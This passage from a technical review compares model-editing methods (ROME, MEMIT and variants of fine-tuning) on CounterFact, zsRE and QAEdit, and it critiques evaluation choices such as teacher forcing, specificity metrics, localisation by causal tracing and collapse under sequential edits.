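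In a blind comparison covering 50 edits, 15 volunteers ranked texts from the unedited GPT-2 XL, a version edited with constrained fine-tuning (FT+L) and a version edited directly with ROME. Three people judged each edit. They were 1.8 times as likely to prefer ROME to FT+L for consistency with the new fact, but 1.3 times as likely to prefer FT+L for fluency.

One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana. Each text began "People in Tirana's twin city speak the language of". The ROME version continued with "the Chinese", while the FT+L version continued with text about Albanians. All three raters found ROME's text the most consistent and FT+L's the most fluent.

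If the ratios describe a simple split of votes between the two methods, ROME won about 64% of the 150 judgements on consistency and 43% of those on fluency. The consistency result is very unlikely to be chance, but a split as uneven as the fluency one would occur about one time in ten even if the texts were equally fluent. Scores on the automatic fluency measure, which mainly detects repetition, were nearly identical (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for FT+L).

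### Whether the comparison was fair

FT+L used much less information than ROME. It learned each fact from a single prompt, while ROME used the same prompt plus random prefixes, a KL term and statistics from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. ROME also needs someone to mark which words of the prompt are the subject, which FT+L doesn't require.

Meng and colleagues tried only three values for FT+L's limit, on 50 CounterFact records, and such a light search may also have lowered its scores. They compared several versions of ROME's prefixes by their CounterFact scores too, so both methods had some tuning on the benchmark later used to rank them.

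That comparison of prefixes partly answers the objection, because ROME's harmonic mean was still 19 points above FT+L's without them. Longer or more numerous prefixes made almost no difference. Prefixes therefore explain little of ROME's success, although they might have helped FT+L more, since it had more room to improve on rewordings.

Meng and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning methods had an advantage too, because they trained only MLP weights at one layer instead of the whole model. This is reasonable, but the more serious imbalance is in the data each method was given to learn from.

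### Fine-tuning on rewordings and unedited facts

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, gave fine-tuning more to learn from. They trained on three sets of facts: the edits $\mathcal{E}$, versions of the edits with random words in front $\mathcal{P}$, and facts that the edits should leave alone $\mathcal{R}$. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta)+L_{\mathcal{P}}(\theta)+L_{\mathcal{R}}(\theta)$$

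where each term is the sum of $-\log P(o\mid p)$ over one of the sets, for a prompt $p$ and its answer $o$. As in FT-M, the loss covers only the answer. There is no limit on the weights.

The second set is called paraphrases, but the printed example is the original sentence with the opening words of a patent ("The present invention relates") in front. This is much like ROME's prefixes.

For single edits to GPT-2 XL, the unedited facts were the 15 most similar to the edit, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. The ROME and FT+L scores come from the ROME paper.

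| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| CounterFact | Fine-tuning with added facts | 98.6 | 87.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| CounterFact | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| zsRE | FT+L | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 | 40.1 |
| zsRE | Fine-tuning with added facts | 100.0 | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.4 |
| zsRE | ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 | 47.9 |

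On CounterFact, the new method closes nearly three quarters of the gap between FT+L and ROME. It protects neighbouring facts about as well as FT+L and generalises about as well as FT, so the trade-off between the two in the 2022 results came largely from the training data. On zsRE, the new method beats ROME.

Their tests with 10,000 edits made together on GPT-J show what each addition does. The last row gives MEMIT's results for comparison.

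| Training on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only, loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| Prefixed versions added | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| Random unedited facts added | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

Restricting the loss to the answer mainly improved efficacy. Adding the prefixed versions raised generalisation by 30 points, and adding the unedited facts nearly doubled specificity. The loss change doesn't help explain FT+L's poor scores, because the formula in the ROME paper already restricted the loss to the new object.

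To get these gains, Gangadhar and Stratos added 15 prefixed versions and 20 unedited facts for each edit, so 10,000 edits became 360,000 training examples. Training took between 2 and 2.5 hours on 8 GPUs. A single edit to GPT-2 XL took about 1.4 seconds, close to ROME's 2 seconds.

The added facts also gave fine-tuning a new advantage. They came from the training part of the same dataset, so they had the same form and relations as the test questions, and for single edits they were the closest ones available. Gangadhar and Stratos removed any triple that appeared in the tests, but the model was still trained on examples very like the specificity test, whereas ROME used only general text. Someone editing a model in practice would need a similar list of facts for every edit.

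The added facts apparently don't have to be true. One of the two examples that Gangadhar and Stratos print places Haines Borough, which is in Alaska, in Nevada. If many of the added facts are false, they may work more by training the model to give different answers for different subjects than by reinforcing facts it already stores.

In the test with 10,000 edits, fine-tuning lowered the fluency score from 622.4 to 352.0, which indicates heavy repetition, while MEMIT kept it at 619.9. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text at the same time restored fluency to 609.2 and lowered the harmonic mean only to 84.8. Restricting training to layers 3 to 5 raised the harmonic mean to 91.1. Both results suggest that the method had room for improvement, but no experiment combined a norm constraint with this richer training data.

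### Scoring complete answers

The tests so far compare probabilities or check a short answer, and a model can pass them even if it can't give a usable reply. Many later papers score edits with **teacher forcing**, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct earlier tokens, even if it got those earlier tokens wrong. The score is the share of predicted tokens that match the correct answer, and the test ends where that answer ends.

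Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this with a test of what a user would see, in which they put an instruction before the question and let the model generate its own answer until it stopped. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the answer was right. They ran both tests on FT-M, which trains on every token of the answer, and on R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME.

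One test question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and the edit's target answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. An edited model gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. If each word counts as one token, this answer scores 3 out of 3 under teacher forcing, because the test ends at "Röntgen". It scores zero under free generation, because the judge is instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect.

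Teacher forcing can also hide a wrong answer. Suppose the edited model begins with "Albert" instead.

| Step | Text supplied after the question | Model's next word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Albert | No |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Yes |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Yes |

The score is 2 out of 3, although the model would probably have answered "Albert Einstein" if it had generated the whole answer itself. The tester supplied the first name, which is the hardest part, and the rest can be predicted from that name almost regardless of the question.

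The tests used zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new dataset of 19,249 questions from three existing general-knowledge question sets. On QAEdit, each model was edited only on questions it had originally got wrong. The table gives efficacy for three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Model | Dataset | FT-M, teacher forcing | FT-M, free generation | ROME, teacher forcing | ROME, free generation |
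|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | zsRE | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.964 | 0.741 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.996 | 0.836 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | QAEdit | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7b | zsRE | 1.000 | 0.441 | 0.757 | 0.608 |
| Mistral-7b | CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.733 | 0.965 | 0.866 |
| Mistral-7b | QAEdit | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.845 | 0.555 |
| Llama-3-8b | zsRE | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.996 | 0.820 |
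| Llama-3-8b | CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.999 | 0.877 |
| Llama-3-8b | QAEdit | 1.000 | 0.560 | 0.987 | 0.691 |

With teacher forcing, FT-M scores perfectly and beats ROME in all nine comparisons. With free generation, ROME leads in five and FT-M in four. ROME does better on zsRE with every model, and results on the other two datasets are mixed. On rewordings, FT-M leads in eight comparisons with teacher forcing and five with free generation. Neither method is clearly better on these results.

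The label "teacher forcing" covers several differences here. Yang, Sun and colleagues varied them separately in a further experiment on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. Their results, put in sequence, show how the scores fall.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Put an instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| Replace teacher forcing with the model's own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 |
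| Have GPT-4o-mini judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 0.528 | 0.556 |

Scores for both methods drop most when the model can keep writing past the length of the correct answer. Much of the difference between the two tests therefore comes from what the models write after the right answer. Repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times is a real defect, but the user still learns who won the prize, so a drop from 1.000 to 0.528 doesn't mean that half the edits failed to store the fact.

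The instruction also affects the scores more than the table shows. Without it, and with no cut-off, FT-M scored 0.202 and ROME 0.478, although the two were nearly equal on the same model and questions when the instruction was present.

The strictness of the test affects generalisation even more. A paper on relations, discussed below, reports that ROME scores 93.4% on CounterFact rewordings with Llama-2 when the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. With teacher forcing on the chat version of the model, ROME scores 45.2% and FT-M scores 50.3%. The models and the versions of ROME differ slightly, and the rewordings may too, but the looser test probably accounts for much of ROME's near-perfect generalisation.

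FT-M's high efficacy came at a cost to other facts. On CounterFact, with free generation, specificity after a single edit was as follows.

| Model | FT-M | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.592 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.138 | 0.845 |

Yang, Sun and colleagues say that single edits have little effect on other knowledge with almost all the methods. That is fair for ROME, but it understates the effect of FT-M, especially on Llama-3-8b. FT-M's results resemble those of unconstrained FT in the ROME paper, where edits succeeded but also changed neighbouring facts.

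They also tested 1,000 QAEdit edits made one after another, and fine-tuning did better than ROME at installing facts. With free generation, FT-M answered 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9% of the edited questions correctly on the three models, while ROME managed 0.1% on each. But FT-M's specificity fell to 0.072, 0.204 and 0.004, so the models had lost nearly all the other knowledge that the test covered. ROME's specificity was no higher than 0.028. With teacher forcing, FT-M still had an efficacy of at least 0.925 on all three models, so anyone who checked only that measure would think the edits had succeeded.

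On Llama-3-8b, FT-M worked best with one edit at a time and got worse as more edits were grouped together, while MEMIT worked best with all 1,000 edits in one group. Both methods got fewer than 30% of the edits right in every setting tested.

### What specificity scores miss

Specificity scores also have problems. In a January 2026 critique, Liu and colleagues first note that many tests compare an edited model's answers with a fixed answer instead of with the original model's answers. They gave an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE, and its answers matched the dataset in only about 33% of cases. For the rest, the test checks whether an edit has preserved knowledge that the model didn't have.

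Exact matching is also too strict for a model that can phrase an answer in many ways. "MIT" counts as wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when the model's answer agreed with the dataset, it matched the expected string only 0.5% of the time.

Teacher forcing has the opposite problem. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. In the same experiment, the model matched 40.6% of answer tokens on questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on questions where it didn't. The score hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer, so it can't show much about whether an edit has erased that knowledge.

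CounterFact's usual test doesn't require an exact match, but it detects only one kind of damage. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model passes if Seattle is still more probable than Paris as the location of Pike Place Market. A model that now places the market in Portland would therefore pass, as long as it still ranks Seattle above Paris.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and varying $\lambda$, the weight on preserving old outputs, by a factor of 10,000. They compared CounterFact's test with two measures of how far the model's predictions had moved from the original model's: the share of prompts for which the most likely next token stayed the same, and the KL divergence.

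| Weight on old outputs, λ | CounterFact specificity | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At MEMIT's usual setting of 15,000, the score on CounterFact's test falls by only 1.6 points, but the most likely next token changes for almost a quarter of the prompts. AlphaEdit and MEMIT also score almost the same on CounterFact's test (87.2% and 87.7%), but AlphaEdit has a higher KL divergence (0.63 against 0.43).

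The proposed measures have weaknesses too. They use only the prediction immediately after the question and count harmless changes of wording as damage. Liu and colleagues also judge the measures partly by how closely they track the change in the layer's outputs for other keys, which MEMIT minimises. The researchers acknowledge that this change doesn't fully determine specificity.

They didn't test fine-tuning, and they made edits in batches of 2,000, so these numbers can't be used to correct the 2022 scores directly. But they do affect how much confidence different parts of the 2022 table deserve. FT's fall from 78.1% to 40.4% is large enough to show serious damage even on an insensitive test. The test is least informative about small losses, so ROME's fall to 75.4% may not be as negligible as it looks. The same caution applies to ROME's 5-point lead over FT+L on GPT-2 XL and their near tie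 on GPT-J.

### Other facts about the edited subject

CounterFact's specificity prompts are all about other subjects, so they don't test whether an edit to the Space Needle's location also changed the model's answer about its architect. Such unintended changes are a particular risk with ROME, because it uses the same key for every fact about a subject.

Liu, Liu and colleagues added this test to CounterFact in *Relation Also Knows*. In their example, ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, and the edited model then also gives British answers about his wife and other matters. An edit passes if the right answer to another question about the same subject remains more probable than the edit's new object. They chose questions that the unedited models answered correctly, so those models score 100%.

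| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity, other subjects | Specificity, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama-2 | FT-L | 24.2 | 17.0 | 81.6 | 99.7 |
| Llama-2 | ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |

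ROME failed about half of these tests, even though they are lenient. On GPT-2 XL, the new object outranked the right answer to an unrelated question in more than half the cases. FT-L did far better on both older models, where its edits almost always worked. It scored 99.7% on Llama-2, but this means little because only 24.2% of those edits passed the efficacy test, compared with 13.8% without editing.

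Some of FT-L's advantage comes from its weak generalisation, because an edit that often fails to appear when someone rewords the question will also tend not to affect questions about other things. Still, users will probably ask about an edited subject more often than about a random neighbour, so this kind of damage matters in practice.

ROME's overall lead over FT-L is smaller in *Relation Also Knows* than in the original comparison, where it was more than 22 points on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Relation Also Knows* averages the four scores, which puts ROME ahead by 5.3 points on GPT-2 XL and 2.4 on GPT-J. The harmonic mean, which the ROME paper used, gives 69.1 for ROME and 68.4 for FT-L on GPT-2 XL, and 75.0 and 72.9, respectively, on GPT-J.

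## Whether it matters where in the model the change is made

Proponents of locate-then-edit methods claim that a model stores its facts in identifiable places, and they recommend editing there. Meng and colleagues identify the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, as that place. The recommendation could be wrong even if the claim is true, because a change elsewhere might work just as well.

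### ROME at different layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by running ROME on GPT-2 XL at different combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, close to the centre of the tracing effect. At earlier or later tokens, edits generalised poorly, changed the model's answers about other subjects, or both. When they edited attention in the late layers, the model could do little more than repeat the new answer.

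They take this match as evidence that they understand where and how the model stores facts. However, ROME could produce much the same pattern wherever the old fact is stored. At "Space", the model hasn't yet read "Needle", so the key is the same as for the Space Shuttle, and an edit there should affect the Shuttle too. After the subject, the key depends on how the prompt continues, so an edit there should generalise poorly to other prompts.

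There is a similar explanation for the middle layers. In the lowest layers, the state at "Needle" may not yet fully represent the building. In the highest layers, attention may already have copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt. The middle layers would then be a good place to insert information about a subject, whether or not the old information is stored there.

### Comparing tracing with edit success for each fact

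The ROME sweep compares averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. Many of these had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9 (counting from 1), the range that MEMIT edits. If tracing is a good guide to editing, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there.

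For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability the model recovered when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then edited the fact at nine layers in turn and scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new object after the edit prompt. A score of 1 means that the new object has become certain, and 0 means that its probability hasn't changed.

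When ROME edited layer 6, its default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success can be predicted from the edited layer, the tracing effect, and both together.

| Method | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
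| Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5% | 5.5% | 77.7% |
| ROME, one layer | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7% | 2.4% | 67.8% |

When constrained fine-tuning changes one layer, the tracing effect alone predicts 6.2% of the variation, but it adds only 0.2 percentage points once the layer is known. Tracing therefore gives an editor almost no information about an individual fact that the layer number doesn't already provide.

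The 94.7% for ROME is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. It changes the output at the subject's last token, and after the last layer there is no more attention to carry that change to the end of the prompt, so an edit there should usually fail. If one of the nine layers scores 0 and the others score 0.98, the difference between them alone produces a variance of

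$$\tfrac19\times\tfrac89\times0.98^2\approx0.095$$

The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a total variance in edit success of about 0.10. Nearly all the variation explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes from failed edits at the last layer. Almost every edit at the other layers succeeds, so there is very little variation for tracing to predict.

The results for constrained fine-tuning are better evidence, because the method can change the output at every token and isn't certain to fail at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues chose the norm constraint by testing layer 6, so some of the difference between layers may come from how well that constraint suits each layer.

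Generalisation scores avoid the problem that nearly every edit succeeds. For ROME, the layer predicts 27.9% of the variation in generalisation, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%. For constrained fine-tuning of one layer, the figures are 6.1% and 6.3%. Tracing again adds very little, and most of the differences between facts remain unexplained even when both are used.

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing fails only because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. They selected the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in the fewest layers. For ROME, the tracing effect still added only 0.2 points. The overall finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for a different localisation method that sets parts of the network's output to zero.

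They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to lower the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one. In another, they added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. Among their main tests, tracing improved predictions of edit success most in this second version, by 3.2 points with constrained fine-tuning of five layers. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did, and few people would want to make such an edit.

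### How an edit can work away from the stored fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a large enough addition can outweigh the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five middle layers each raise Seattle's score by 0.6 relative to Paris's, putting it 3 ahead. An edit to another layer that adds 4 to Paris's score makes the model answer "Paris", although the five middle layers still favour Seattle.

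They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is still a hypothesis. They note that it would be surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

Tracing also does not measure which weights an editor should change to get a new answer with little damage.

This matters for anyone who uses edits to test where a model stores facts. ROME's success at layer 18, or at layer 25 of GPT-J, doesn't show that the old fact was stored there. Lowering the probability of the true answer also doesn't show that the model has lost the information, because the edit could have overridden it without erasing it. Someone who wants to remove private information from a model would need a stronger test.

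### Where fine-tuning works best

The ROME paper contained a hint that fine-tuning doesn't favour the traced layers. For their fine-tuning baselines, Meng and colleagues chose layers 0, 1 and 21, none of which ROME edits. Their search was small, though, so the exact layers may not mean much.

The BERT experiments support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that training the first or last block usually gave better results than training a middle one. When they first trained the model on the original facts, the last block was best for a small number of changes. As the number of changed facts grew, the first block (block 0) became the best in both BERT-Base and BERT-Large. Block 0 was also best for changing 32 facts in BERT-Base when they skipped the preliminary training and started from the pretrained model.

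Changing more facts of the same kind moved the best site from one end of the network to the other, which suggests that the best site isn't simply where the model stores its facts. But Zhu and colleagues didn't trace where any facts were stored, and they scored blocks by the mean of two accuracies, so the shift could partly reflect how that mean trades off new facts against old ones.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger sweep, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B at every layer. They tested five options per layer: the whole layer, all of its attention, all of its MLP, the MLP's up-projection (the matrix that expands the input), and the MLP's down-projection. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so this made 160 sites. For each site, they trained a separate copy of the model on 1,000 zsRE facts, apparently without a limit on the weights.

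Fine-tuning reached near-perfect efficacy at nearly every site, including attention, which locate-then-edit methods usually don't change. Training the down-projection was the most reliable, while training a whole layer, or all of its attention or MLP weights, occasionally gave worse results at particular layers. The down-projection, the usual target of direct editing, is therefore a good choice for fine-tuning too, though not the only one.

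The sites differed much more in their other effects. Generalisation peaked in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Yang and colleagues also measured general capability in the sweep, using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and translation. It too had an early and a late peak, but was highest when they trained the later layers. Training more of a layer improved generalisation, while training only one MLP matrix preserved capability better.

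They gave priority to capability because more training examples can improve generalisation. They chose the down-projection of layer 22 for Llama-3-8B and all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B. The best site in Qwen2.5-7B was the down-projection of layer 6, although later layers also worked well. Later layers therefore generally work well, but no single layer is best for every model.

The next table compares training the whole model with training only the chosen site, to show how much the site can matter. Both use the same software and 3,000 zsRE facts. Capability is the average score on five benchmarks.

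| Model | Capability before editing | Whole model: generalisation | Whole model: capability | One site: generalisation | One site: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.3 | 87.6 | 40.4 | 79.1 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 87.4 | 16.1 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 84.7 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 60.8 |

Efficacy was at least 95% in all six cases. On Llama-3-8B, training the whole model improved generalisation by 8.5 points over training one site but reduced capability by almost 17 points. On Mistral-7B, it destroyed most of the model's usefulness. Qwen2.5-7B lost no capability with either kind of training, so the harm from training the whole model depends on the model.

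Hase and colleagues found a related pattern for single edits to GPT-J. They had the unedited model complete prompts such as "The Space Needle is a", then measured how much less probability the edited model assigned to the resulting texts. The drop was generally smaller for edits to later layers, although edits to earlier layers tended to do better on the other measures. Later edits may be safer because fewer layers remain to process the changed output, which could also be why they generalise less, but neither paper tests this explanation.

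The choice of layer didn't predict every side effect. In the GPT-J experiments, it accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in damage to neighbouring facts with constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and 1.1% with ROME. The sweep by Yang and colleagues adds little here because they measured general capability instead of specificity. Editing a layer could preserve a model's ability to solve maths problems and still damage neighbouring facts, such as those about Pike Place Market.

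### Training only selected neurons

Fine-tuning can also target much smaller parts of the model. *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced TNF-DA, which trains only the neurons that matter most for the fact. A neuron here is a single entry of the key $k$, together with the weights that produce it and the weights that multiply it.

To find these neurons, they add noise to the whole prompt, restore one neuron at a time to its original value, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, about 1% of neurons contributed strongly to a given fact. Most of the others had almost no effect, and a few lowered the probability of the right answer.

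But different facts often share selected neurons. Among facts with the same relation, the most common neuron was selected for an average of 99% of the facts in GPT-2 Small and 95% in GPT-2 Medium. Relations with similar meanings, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared neurons. The noise may contribute to this sharing because it covers the words for the relation as well as the subject, so restoring a neuron that carries information about the relation should also help.

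This overlap makes neighbouring facts vulnerable, because they share the relation of the edited fact. Zhou and colleagues therefore add prompts about other subjects with the same relation and penalise the model if its predictions for them change. They also train on the edit with random prefixes in front. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{gen}}+\alpha L_{\text{loc}}$$

where $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the loss on the new object, $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions for the other subjects, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. They tested the method with 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, using only facts that the model knew beforehand.

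| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.8 | 70.0 | 30.7 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 90.0 | 20.9 | 62.4 |
| TNF-DA | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 |

TNF-DA is far better than constrained fine-tuning on generalisation and specificity, and comes close to ROME. But this comparison doesn't show that selecting neurons is the reason, because TNF-DA also uses prefixes and a penalty for changing related predictions. Gangadhar and Stratos made large gains with prefixes and extra facts without selecting any neurons. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons with the same data and loss would isolate the effect of where the change is made.

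The finding about shared neurons may be more informative than the scores. If the neurons that matter most for one fact also matter for hundreds of others, locating them doesn't by itself make an edit specific. Training fewer weights changes less of the model, but can concentrate the damage on the facts most similar to the edited one.

### The best defence of localisation

A defender of localisation can reply that the test by Hase and colleagues refutes a claim that the ROME paper didn't make. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, whether tracing for a particular fact peaks at layer 12 or layer 20 shouldn't predict whether an edit succeeds. Tracing would still be useful for choosing the kind of layer, its approximate depth and the token.

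There is reasonably good evidence that the choice of token and kind of layer matters. Hase and colleagues themselves credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP outputs at the last subject token, and they accept that ROME works better there than at other tokens. They also accept that MLP layers are better to edit than attention layers, but they point out that tracing found large effects in both and that it took editing experiments to decide between them.

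The choice of layer is harder to defend. ROME installs the new answer almost equally well at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so the case for particular layers has to rest on generalisation and specificity, as in the sweep on GPT-2 XL. The early peak in generalisation that Yang and colleagues found offers some support, since layers 3 to 8 are also the ones MEMIT edits in GPT-J. But the models are different, and tracing doesn't explain why generalisation has a second peak much later or why changes there preserve capability best.

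This defence also makes localisation less useful for fine-tuning. An editor can use an average trace to decide where to start with ROME, but not to find which layer suits a particular fact, and the trace wouldn't have led to layer 22 of Llama-3-8B. Testing a few layers directly, with rewordings, neighbouring facts and ordinary benchmarks, is a better way to choose where to fine-tune.

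## Tests with thousands of changed facts

Someone who keeps a model up to date makes many edits to the same copy. Any damage from one edit therefore remains when the next begins, unlike in the tests of single edits.

### How the damage builds up

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 CounterFact edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used four random sets of facts and never edited the same subject twice. About every ten edits, they tested whether the model still gave the new answers from earlier edits and how well it did on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

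With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighbouring facts and GLUE performance. Then it suddenly lost most of its earlier edits, could no longer do the GLUE tasks, and became increasingly hard to edit. This breakdown happened after as few as 100 edits with one set of facts and as many as 1,000 with another.

The slow decline is unsurprising given ROME's formula. Equation 5 protects outputs for keys sampled from Wikipedia text, but this sample doesn't include the keys of facts edited earlier, so each new edit can shift the outputs for those facts a little. If each shift is 1% as large as a full edit, 1,000 shifts in unrelated directions add up to $\sqrt{1000}\times1\%$, or about 32% of a full edit, while 1,000 shifts in the same direction add up to ten full edits.

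Models withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME. When Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model broke down after about 1,400 edits. Until then, it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME. GPT-J kept its GLUE performance, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it broke down.

The tests also covered constrained fine-tuning, with the same L∞ limits as in the ROME paper. It never caused a sudden breakdown, and nearly all new edits succeeded. But the model retained only a few earlier edits at any time, and its GLUE scores fell steadily. Without the limits, the model deteriorated immediately.

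One reason it didn't help more may be that the limit resets with each edit, so 1,000 edits to GPT-J could move a weight by as much as 0.05.

### Single edits that break a model

Gupta and colleagues then took each fact at which ROME had broken the model and edited it into a fresh copy. That single edit broke the copy too. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. It would take about 170,000 normal edits to move the weights that far if each edit moved them in an unrelated direction. MEMIT had no such edits. The fact that broke the model after a long sequence of MEMIT edits did no comparable harm when it was edited first.

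The paper called these "disabling edits" a fundamental limitation of ROME, but the cause turned out to be an error in the code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published program mixed two keys. ROME should use $k_*$, the average over texts with random prefixes, throughout. In some places, the program instead used $k^o$, the key from the prompt without a prefix:

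$$\Delta_{\text{code}}=\frac{(v_*-Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k^o}$$

The denominator in equation 5 uses only one key, $k_*$, and is always positive. The program uses two different keys, and if they hardly overlap, it divides by a number close to zero. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $k_*=(1,\,0)$ and $k^o=(0.01,\,1)$. The correct denominator is 1, but the program's is 0.01, so the weight change is 100 times as large for the same gap.

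The faulty formula still returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k^o$, so the model can give the new answer to the edit prompt even if the rest of it has stopped working. A test of efficacy alone might not reveal the problem.

Gupta and colleagues tried two repairs. r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, as the original derivation does, while p-ROME uses the key without prefixes everywhere. The table gives their results for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first made separately and then in sequence.

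| Version | Separate: efficacy | Separate: generalisation | Separate: specificity | In sequence: efficacy | In sequence: generalisation | In sequence: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

The error made little difference to edits made separately, so it doesn't undermine the 2022 comparison between ROME and FT+L. When edits are made in sequence, r-ROME avoids the sudden collapse and keeps most of them. But its specificity is poor at 59.5%, compared with 83.0% for unedited GPT-J in the ROME paper and about 50% for a model that ranked the old and new objects at random. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the edited layer still drifts and that performance on other tasks still declines over many edits.

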